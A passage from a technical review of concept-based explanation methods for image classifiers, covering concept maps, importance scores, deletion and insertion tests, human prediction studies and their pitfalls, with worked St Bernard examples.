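As printed, their formula for the coefficient differs from CRAFT's by fitting each concept to the activations separately, which matters when concepts overlap. Suppose a sentence in the two-concept example has activations (2, 1), and one word contributes (1, 1), which is one unit of the second concept. Deleting the word leaves (1, 0).

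| | Concept 1, before and after | Concept 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted together | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Fitted separately | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

The joint fit correctly assigns the word to the second concept alone. With separate fits, both coefficients fall by 1, so the word would be coloured as strongly for the first concept, which it doesn't express, as for the second. The formula may be shorthand for a joint fit, but if the software follows it literally, similar concepts such as "technically good movie" and "good comedy" would tend to highlight the same words.

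### Where a concept affects the class score

None of these maps depends on the class. In the St Bernard photo, a map of the grass concept would highlight the lawn, even though grass adds nothing to the St Bernard logit. A map has to include g to show where a concept affects the score.

MCD does this at the last layer with concept relevance heatmaps. Vielhaben and colleagues compute each concept's relevance at every position. Averaging these values over all positions gives the concept's contribution to the logit. At every position, the maps of all the concepts and of the complement add up to a class activation map, a standard heatmap for the whole class. They still add up after the maps are enlarged. In the astronaut example, such a method could split the ordinary "shovel" heatmap into layers for dirt, ski pants and so on that add up to the original heatmap.

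When a concept is a single direction, as in NMF, its relevance at each position is its coefficient there times the fixed number cᵢ. The coefficient map for the St Bernard's head would be multiplied by 7, the map for the fur by 3 and the map for the grass by 0. So at the last layer a relevance map is the coefficient map rescaled, and publishing the coefficient map with cᵢ gives the same information.

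The activation and relevance maps can have different shapes for MCD's larger concepts. A concept for a dog's coat might have one direction for white patches, with a class weight of 2, and another for black patches, with a weight of −1. The activation map would show the whole coat, because it depends only on the length of the concept's part. The relevance map would be positive on the white patches and negative on the black ones. The shapes can also differ at earlier layers, where g may treat fur in the middle of a photo differently from fur at its edge.

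Relevance heatmaps locate contributions on the feature map, but one can also trace those contributions back to pixels. In OPTIMUS-Prime, Hoarau and colleagues start from the last-layer units that are enough to secure the predicted class. They compute integrated gradients for these units along a path from a black image, multiply each unit's pixel scores by its weight for the class, and add them up. They also offer DeepLIFT, which replaces the path with a single comparison between the image and the black baseline. This gives one heatmap for all the units, so a pixel can appear blank if it raises the class score through one unit and lowers it through another. To apply this method to a factorized concept, one would multiply the pixel scores for its coefficient by cᵢ.

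It is easy to mistake one of these maps for another, because they all look like coloured clouds over a photo.

| What the map shows | How to compute it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network expresses the concept | Coefficients at each position | ICE, MCD's activation maps, probably CRAFT's software |
| Which parts of the input cause the concept | Gradients back to the pixels, or masks | CRAFT's implicit differentiation, COCKATIEL |
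| Where the concept affects the class score | Either of the above, combined with the class weights | MCD's relevance heatmaps, OPTIMUS-Prime |

CRAFT's figures place the concept maps next to a ranking of the concepts by importance, which makes readers more likely to mistake a concept's location for its importance. The bright patch beneath the astronaut shows where the dirt is, while the importance score shows whether the dirt mattered to the classifier's decision.

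### Activations far from their cause

In convolutional networks, a concept is often expressed in the same place as the image content that caused it, because each position takes in information only from the area around it. Vision transformers have no such built-in restriction. They divide an image into square patches, keep a list of activations for each patch, and can pass information between any two patches at every layer through self-attention. Vielhaben and colleagues still apply MCD's maps to a vision transformer, arguing that such networks learn during training to keep information near its source.

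Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested how reliable this is. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch activations at each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. One concept, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced this activation back to the input and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The concept appeared only when a picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face. Anyone who looked only at the most active patch would have concluded that the concept had something to do with floors.

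CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation) treats the concept's activation at one patch as the output and uses an attribution method to find the input patches responsible for it. This doesn't require implicit differentiation, because a sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients directly from the activations, with a weighted sum and a ReLU. CaFE can use ordinary gradients, integrated gradients, a mask-based version of SHAP, or AttnLRP, which starts with the concept's activation and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, including those that arrive through attention.

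To compare these methods, Han and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches of the original in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the concept's activation recovered. They also tried ordering the patches by how active the concept was in each, which is how researchers usually locate such concepts. Throughout the network, the patches that CaFE picked restored the activation much faster than the most active patches did, and AttnLRP gave the best results. CaFE had a small advantage even for concepts that appeared in the expected place. Han and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the difference is hard to quantify.

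The test favours CaFE somewhat. Activation maps were never meant to predict which patches would restore the activation, and a mostly blank image is an unusual input for the network. But people read activation maps as if they showed what caused the activation, and the test is good evidence that this is unreliable.

It is less clear how often a concept's most active patches differ from the patches that caused it to activate. Han and colleagues describe such mismatches as frequent, but when they checked the first 100 concepts at each layer by hand, the share with a mismatch peaked at about 14%. That peak was at layer 22, near the end of the network, where the mismatched concepts included abstract ones such as "three" and "knight in armour". Before the ninth layer there were very few mismatches, and all of them involved the class token, an extra list of activations that doesn't belong to any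 patch.

Even at the worst layer, about six in seven concepts were active roughly where their cause was. With only 100 concepts checked, the true share of mismatches at that layer could plausibly be between 9% and 22%. The first 100 may also not be typical, because the researchers used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which tends to put its broadest concepts first. They acknowledge that judging a mismatch by eye is subjective.

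CRAFT and MCD usually work on late layers, so the problem affects them more than the average over all layers would suggest. For a vision transformer, a coefficient map at the last layer needs checking against the input, either by tracing the coefficient back to the pixels or by covering the highlighted patch and fitting again. CRAFT's crops provide some protection when people interpret the concepts, since pills outside a crop of bare floor can't affect the crop's activation. The crops don't provide this protection when CRAFT then maps the concept in a full photo.

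## Testing whether the scores and maps can be trusted

An activation map that placed "despair" on a patch of bare floor looked correct until Han and colleagues traced the activation back to the spilled pills. Importance scores can also mislead, because an estimator returns a number for every concept, whether or not the network depends on it. Checking a score or a map requires changing something and seeing whether the network's output changes as predicted.

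### Three tests that edit the concepts

In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from work on pixel heatmaps. All three leave the image alone, edit its concept coefficients and record the class logit. C-Deletion goes as follows:

1. Fit the image's coefficients u with the concept bank fixed, and score every concept.
2. Run g on the rebuilt activations uVᵀ and record the logit.
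3. Set the highest-scoring concept's coefficient to zero, run g again and record the new logit.
4. Do the same with the next concept, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until none remains.
5. Plot the logit against the number of concepts removed, average the curves over many images and measure the area under the result.

A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. C-Insertion uses the same order but starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts one at a time, so the curve should rise early and a larger area is better.

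C-μFidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

1. Choose how many concepts to remove at once, such as 5 out of 25.
2. Draw a random set of that size and add up its scores.
3. Set those coefficients to zero, run g and record how far the logit falls.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred sets and compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the falls.

A correlation of 1 means that the summed scores predict the effect of every removal, up to a fixed scale and offset.

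In the St Bernard example, the head contributes 7 to the logit, the fur 1.5 and the grass nothing. The areas below are fractions of the area under a flat curve at 8.5.

| Order | Logit during deletion | Area | Logit during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, fur, grass | 8.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0, 7, 8.5, 8.5 | 0.77 |
| Average over all orders | 8.5, 5.7, 2.8, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 2.8, 5.7, 8.5 | 0.50 |
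| Grass, fur, head | 8.5, 8.5, 7, 0 | 0.77 | 0, 0, 1.5, 8.5 | 0.23 |

At the last layer, deleting concepts in random order gives a straight line on average. A good deletion curve lies well below that line, and a curve above it is worse than random.

In each row, the deletion and insertion logits at any step add up to 8.5, because one test restores exactly the concepts that the other removes. This sum is always constant at the last layer, so running both tests gives no more information than running one. The tests can give conflicting results at earlier layers, or when the output is a probability or an accuracy.

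The area also depends on the concept bank. If one concept supplies nearly all of the logit, even a crude ranking gives a steep curve, while if 25 concepts contribute equally, the best possible ranking gives a straight line. A fairer way to compare banks is to rescale the deletion area:

(random area − measured area) ÷ (random area − best area)

The rescaled score is 1 for the best removal order and 0 for a typical random one. Removing the St Bernard's fur before its head gives an area of 0.44 and a rescaled score of only 0.21. The contributions give the best order directly at the last layer, but at earlier layers one would have to search for it.

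### Sobol indices against TCAV

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on a trained ResNet50V2, ranking the concepts first by Sobol index and then by TCAV score. They used 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of five random seeds, or half a million in total. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests. It also did so when they replaced NMF with PCA, a method they call RCA without spelling out the name, or independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coefficients vary independently.

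The experiment compared Sobol indices only with TCAV, which is a weak baseline. At the last layer, TCAV's score can only be 0 or 1, so most concepts in its ranking are tied. Fel and colleagues don't name the layer when they describe the test, but TCAV ignores the size of the slopes at every layer. Occlusion and gradient times input would have been harder to beat, and at the last layer no ranking can beat them. The experiment is therefore a good reason to stop using TCAV for ranking, but not to prefer Sobol indices to estimators that take less computation. The results are also available only as curves, without areas, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

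Bhusal and colleagues later compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, running both themselves. They seem to have ranked every method's concepts by Sobol index, so the comparison tested the concept banks more than the estimators. They recorded the network's accuracy instead of the logit and measured the area above the deletion curve, so higher scores are better in both tests. Their figures aren't comparable with those of Fel and colleagues.

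| Network and images | Deletion, ICE | Deletion, CRAFT | Insertion, ICE | Insertion, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.908 | 0.932 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.916 | 0.886 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.906 | 0.764 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.910 | 0.953 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.858 | 0.960 |

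CRAFT beats ICE on deletion in all six rows, but ICE beats CRAFT on insertion in three of them, so running only one of the tests could be misleading. With ICE, adding a few concepts is enough to restore the right label, but many must be removed before the network loses it. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if any one of several concepts is enough to secure the label, removing one does little.

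Bhusal and colleagues also report a Gini index of the importance scores, which is 0 when all concepts score the same and close to 1 when one dominates. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, it was 0.537 for ICE, 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.895 for FACE. A high value allows a short explanation, but not necessarily a correct one. Sobol indices also inflate the Gini index, because at the last layer they square the contributions. Squaring the St Bernard's three contributions raises their Gini index from 0.55 to 0.64.

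### Better scores near the output

Fel and colleagues made a broader comparison in their 2023 framework, running all three tests with eight estimators at the outputs of four successive blocks of a ResNet50 and averaging over 10 ImageNet classes. On average, faithfulness improved towards the end of the network on every test.

Part of this improvement was inevitable because only averaging and a weighted sum remain after the final block. In that case, the optimality theorems guarantee that four estimators get the highest possible scores. Another part may come from extraction, which also worked better near the output. If a concept bank reconstructs the activations poorly, the curve can start from a different logit, which shifts the area under it however good the ranking is. C-μFidelity is the safest of the three metrics for comparing layers because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of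 the logit.

The finding conflicts with CRAFT's remedy for unclear concepts, which is to split them into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. The sub-concepts may be easier to recognize, but importance scores are less reliable at that layer. Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on people but did not report deletion or insertion curves for them. A cautious compromise is to use the sub-concepts to describe what a concept contains and to score only the original concept, at the last layer. For the "shovel" label, dirt would then have one score, with soil and gravel listed under it without scores.

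Anyone who needs scores for the sub-concepts should run C-μFidelity at that layer with several set sizes. If the correlation is high for single concepts but drops for sets of five, the scores predict the effect of removing one concept but not of removing several together.

### Whether people can predict the network

A steep curve doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone, so for the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a classifier's answers, using a test that Colin, Fel and their co-authors had designed. Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They could look back at the five studied examples while predicting.

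The utility of an explanation is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanation helped. The three scenarios used a husky-or-wolf classifier with a bias to discover, a leaf classifier whose cues are hard for non-experts to see, and a classifier that makes complicated mistakes in telling kit foxes from red foxes. The table gives the number of participants in brackets where Fel and colleagues list it.

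| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 (Saliency, SmoothGrad) | 1.00 (Saliency) |
| ACE | 1.15 (22 people) | 1.05 (24 people) | 0.78 (31 people) |
| CRAFT concepts without maps | 1.38 (22 people) | 1.12 (31 people) | 0.88 (26 people) |
| CRAFT | 1.53 (32 people) | 1.15 (32 people) | 0.87 (22 people) |

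The three husky groups add up to 76 people, but Fel and colleagues give a total of 84. They list participants only for the three concept conditions, so the heatmap and control figures probably come from people recruited for the earlier study.

The husky result is still impressive. People who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's decisions correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM and 62% without explanations. People who saw only CRAFT's concepts reached 85%, so adding the maps raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

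CRAFT's lead on leaves is too small to be meaningful. The CRAFT group gave roughly 670 answers and got 86.1% right, against 85.0% for SmoothGrad, a difference of about seven answers. The control group's scores varied around 1 by more than that. In the abstract, Fel and colleagues describe the improvement in two of the three scenarios as significant, but they report no tests or confidence intervals for it.

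On foxes, no method did clearly better than showing no explanations. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, about chance, compared with 60% for those who saw none. The CRAFT group's accuracy also fell from 56.5% in the first round to 49.4% in the third. The concepts may have drawn attention to ears and fur that both kinds of fox share. If so, scoring the concepts by their importance to the difference between the two fox logits might help, but the study didn't include this.

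The study tests the crops, ranking and maps together, so it can't show that the Sobol indices were right. People might have done just as well with the concepts ranked by their coefficients. A fairer test of the scores would give two groups the same concepts and maps, but use a different estimator to rank the concepts for each group.

### Random weights and generated images

Researchers had found that some heatmap methods produce much the same picture for a trained network and an untrained one, so those pictures can't explain what the network learned. Fel and colleagues checked CRAFT for this by replacing the weights of a ResNet50V2 with random numbers and extracting the three most important concepts for "chain saw". The engine and blade concepts disappeared, and the new concepts mostly grouped image crops by colour.

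CRAFT passes this check, as the CRAFT paper concludes, but the check covers one class, was judged by eye, and tests the concepts rather than their scores. Changing all the weights also changes the concept bank, so the old and new scores can't be compared concept by concept.

A more informative version would keep h and the bank and randomize only g. The concepts and their coefficients then stay the same, and only their importance should change. At the last layer, if the random weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, a concept's squared contribution is on average proportional to uᵢ²‖vᵢ‖², which depends only on how strongly the concept is present. For the St Bernard, this quantity is 5 for the head, 0.5 for the fur and 45 for the grass, so the grass would usually rank first, although it ranks last with the real weights. If another classifier's real ranking looks just like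 the average ranking under random weights, its scores may reflect little more than how strongly each concept is present.

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the crops represent each concept fairly. They generated images from scratch, adjusting each one to make its activations both large in the concept's direction and closely aligned with it. These images resembled the crops for concepts from "chain saw", "English springer" and "golf ball". This check protects against reading too much into a few crops, although the comparison was again by eye, and the method uses penalties to keep the generated images realistic.

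### What the removal tests miss

A removal test favours estimators that share its baseline, so a good result on C-Deletion doesn't show that zero is the right baseline. One can repeat the test, replacing the coefficients with zero, then with the class average, then with those of another image from the class. A concept that ranks near the top each time matters under several definitions of absence.

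A stricter test needs no replacement value. Hoarau and colleagues check whether fixing a set of units guarantees the predicted class whatever values the others take, and the same check works for the top-ranked concepts. Suppose the St Bernard's score exceeds its closest rival's by 5u₁ − u₂ + 0.5u₃ − 1, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the coefficients of the head, fur and grass. In the collected images, these range from 0 to 2, 0 to 2 and 0 to 4. With the head fixed at 1, the lead is smallest when fur is 2 and grass is 0, and it is still 2. Fixing the head alone therefore guarantees the label within these ranges, but a new image could fall outside them. Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge that, for activations without an upper limit, sampling gives only a statistical guarantee.

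Deleting a concept also creates unfamiliar activations, which at an earlier layer can make the logit fall steeply even if the concept matters little. Measuring the distance from each edited activation to the nearest real ones can help detect this. Fel and colleagues used such a distance for full reconstructions in the 2023 framework, and it can also be used after each deletion.

Controls help as well. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses two in a small study of a network that identifies 70 families of aircraft. Sharma trains an autoencoder with 8,192 concepts on the network's final feature map, picks eight recognizable concepts, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and sets each to zero. The first control sets a random concept to zero instead. The second encodes and decodes the activations without removing any concept, which measures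 the damage from reconstruction alone.

The second control is necessary even for the St Bernard. Its real logit is 9.1, and removing the grass from the rebuilt activations gives 8.5. Subtracting 8.5 from 9.1 would attribute 0.6 to the grass, although all of that comes from the residual. The rebuilt logit was already 8.5 with the grass included, so using it as the baseline gives the correct answer of zero. Sharma's autoencoder explains 99.8% of the variance in the test activations, so this error should be small there, but NMF with 25 concepts leaves much more of the variance unexplained.

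The random concept used as a control should have a coefficient similar in size to that of the concept being tested. In a sparse autoencoder, most concepts are inactive at any given position, so setting a random one to zero will usually change nothing, and any active concept will look important by comparison. This is less of a problem with NMF, where many of the concepts in an image are active.

None of the three protocols measures the residual. C-Deletion starts from the rebuilt activations, so a bank that misses most of the logit can still have a perfect-looking curve, and at the last layer its C-μFidelity can still equal 1. Plotting the real logit as a horizontal line above the curve shows how much is missing. The residual can also be added back before every run of g, as Guo and colleagues do in their language models. The St Bernard's deletion curve then starts at 9.1 and ends at 0.6 instead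 of 0, where 0.6 is the part of the logit that the concepts don't explain. At an earlier layer, adding the residual back may also keep the edited activations closer to real ones, though it can bring back negative values.

### Testing a map

The original paper's evidence for CRAFT's maps comes from the human study. Adding the maps raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points on huskies and wolves, by 1.5 on leaves, and not at all on foxes. The maps were sometimes useful, but these results don't show that the bright regions caused the concept to activate. CaFE tests this more directly by measuring how quickly selected patches restore an activation.

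Sharma uses a simpler method that also suits factorized concepts. It blurs the patch where a concept is most active, then the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and repeats both blurs at a random position in the same image. Blurring removes detail without adding hard edges, as a grey square would. For each version, Sharma records the concept's activation, the logit, the class probability, whether the predicted label changes, and the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

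With CRAFT, one would refit the coefficients after each blur. If the map is correct, blurring the bright region should lower the concept's coefficient much more than blurring a random region of the same size. Suppose blurring the dog's face lowers the head coefficient from 1 to 0.2 and the logit from 9.1 to 3.2. The head accounts for 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 of the 5.9 drop in the logit, and the other 0.3 comes from other concepts or the residual. This checks the map and the importance score together, on a real image that has gone through the whole network.

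If the coefficient falls but the logit hardly changes, the map may correctly locate a concept that doesn't matter to the classifier's decision. If the logit falls but the coefficient doesn't, the region contains evidence that belongs to another concept or to none.

### What activations alone can't settle

Some people rank concepts without editing anything, by collecting activations and outputs for many inputs and looking for concepts that go up and down with the class score. Guo and colleagues proved that such data can't, in general, determine what an edit will do.

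Suppose every St Bernard photo contains equal amounts of head and grass, so u₁ = u₂. Three very different classifiers would then give the same logits.

| Class score | Logit of a photo with one unit of each | Logit after removing the grass |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 |
| 100u₁ − 99u₂ | 1 | 100 |

More photos like these cannot distinguish the three cases, because the grass never varies separately from the head. The grass correlates perfectly with the logit in all three, but removing the grass leaves the logit unchanged in one case, lowers it by 1 in another and raises it by 99 in the third.

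The general proof uses the same trick. Take any function g that fits the data, and add a term that is zero for every observed input:

g(a) + ζ · (a − a₁)

Here a₁ is one of the observed activations, and ζ is perpendicular to all the differences between them, so the new function matches every observation. But if the average edit has a component outside the span of those differences, we can choose ζ to make the edit's average effect any number, positive or negative. More elaborate statistics on the same data don't help, because they would also be the same for both functions.

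Despite the proof, anyone who has the network can still measure importance, because running g on the edited activations or computing g's gradient supplies the missing information. Occlusion, Sobol indices and gradient times input each use one of these methods. The proof's limit applies to scores based on how often a concept occurs, how large its coefficient is or how well it correlates with the label. It also applies to Shapley effects when they rely on the natural variation of the coefficients, which is why they can assign importance to grass that the classifier ignores.

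Guo and colleagues also break down the error that results from fitting a straight line to a concept's activation and the output and using it to predict an edit. The error has three parts:

- The slope of the line can differ from the network's average local slope. For the score min(u, 1) and two images with u = 0.5 and u = 3.5, the fitted slope is 1/6, but the local slopes are 1 and 0, which average ½.
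- Other concepts can vary along with the one in the fit, as the head does with the grass, while the edit changes only one of them.
- The size of the edit can vary with the local slope. Removing the concept from the same two images is a small edit where the slope is 1 and a large edit where it is 0, so multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives the wrong answer.

These errors were large in their language models. For concepts chosen by a statistical method, the gradient typically gave an effect 3–5% as large as the fitted line implied. In 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the concept with the largest measured effect 16 times, the statistical method 3 times and the fitted slope once.

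The gradient also becomes less accurate as edits get larger. It matched the measured effects almost exactly for small edits, and it nearly always got the direction right for edits about as large as a concept's strongest activation. At five times that size, it was off by more than half its value in most cases. In the example with min(u, 1), removing the concept lowers the score by 0.5 in one image and 1 in the other, an average of 0.75, but the gradient predicts an average of 0.25. This error can't occur at the last layer of an image classifier, because the slope of the logit is constant there. At earlier layers, removing the concept gives better evidence than the gradient does.

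### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt activations give another label or a much lower logit | The residual contains evidence that the classifier uses | Report the residual's contribution, add concepts, or include the predictions in the fit as FACE does |
| A concept is strong in every image but scores near zero | The classifier ignores it, or another concept can replace it | Remove it together with other concepts, not only alone |
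| Removing the top-ranked concept raises the class score | The estimator has no sign, and the concept counts against the class | Add the sign, or use uᵢcᵢ at the last layer |
| The ranking changes when the factorization runs again | Several concept banks fit the activations | Keep only the concepts that recur, and report how often they do |
| The ranking changes although the bank stays fixed | The estimator uses too few random masks | Use more masks, or the exact formula at the last layer |
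| Occlusion scores don't add up to g(u) − g(0) | Concepts interact | Measure joint removals, and name the rule that divides the credit |
| Insertion looks good but deletion looks poor | Several concepts can each secure the label | Report sets of concepts that suffice, and run both tests |
| Removing random concepts hurts as much as removing the top ones | The edits produce unfamiliar activations, or the scores carry no information | Measure the distance to real activations, and replace coefficients with averages instead of zero |
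| The scores hardly differ from those with a random g | The scores mostly follow presence | Compare each concept's score with its contribution to the logit |
| The crops of a concept have nothing in common | Separate features have merged by the last layer | Split the concept at an earlier layer, and keep the original concept's score |
| The map highlights something unrelated to the crops | The activation sits away from its cause | Blur the bright region and a random one, and refit the coefficients |
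| The map is bright but the label doesn't depend on the region | The map shows where the concept is, not its effect on the class | Multiply the map by cᵢ |
| People still can't predict the classifier | The rival classes share the top concepts | Score the concepts for the difference between the two logits |
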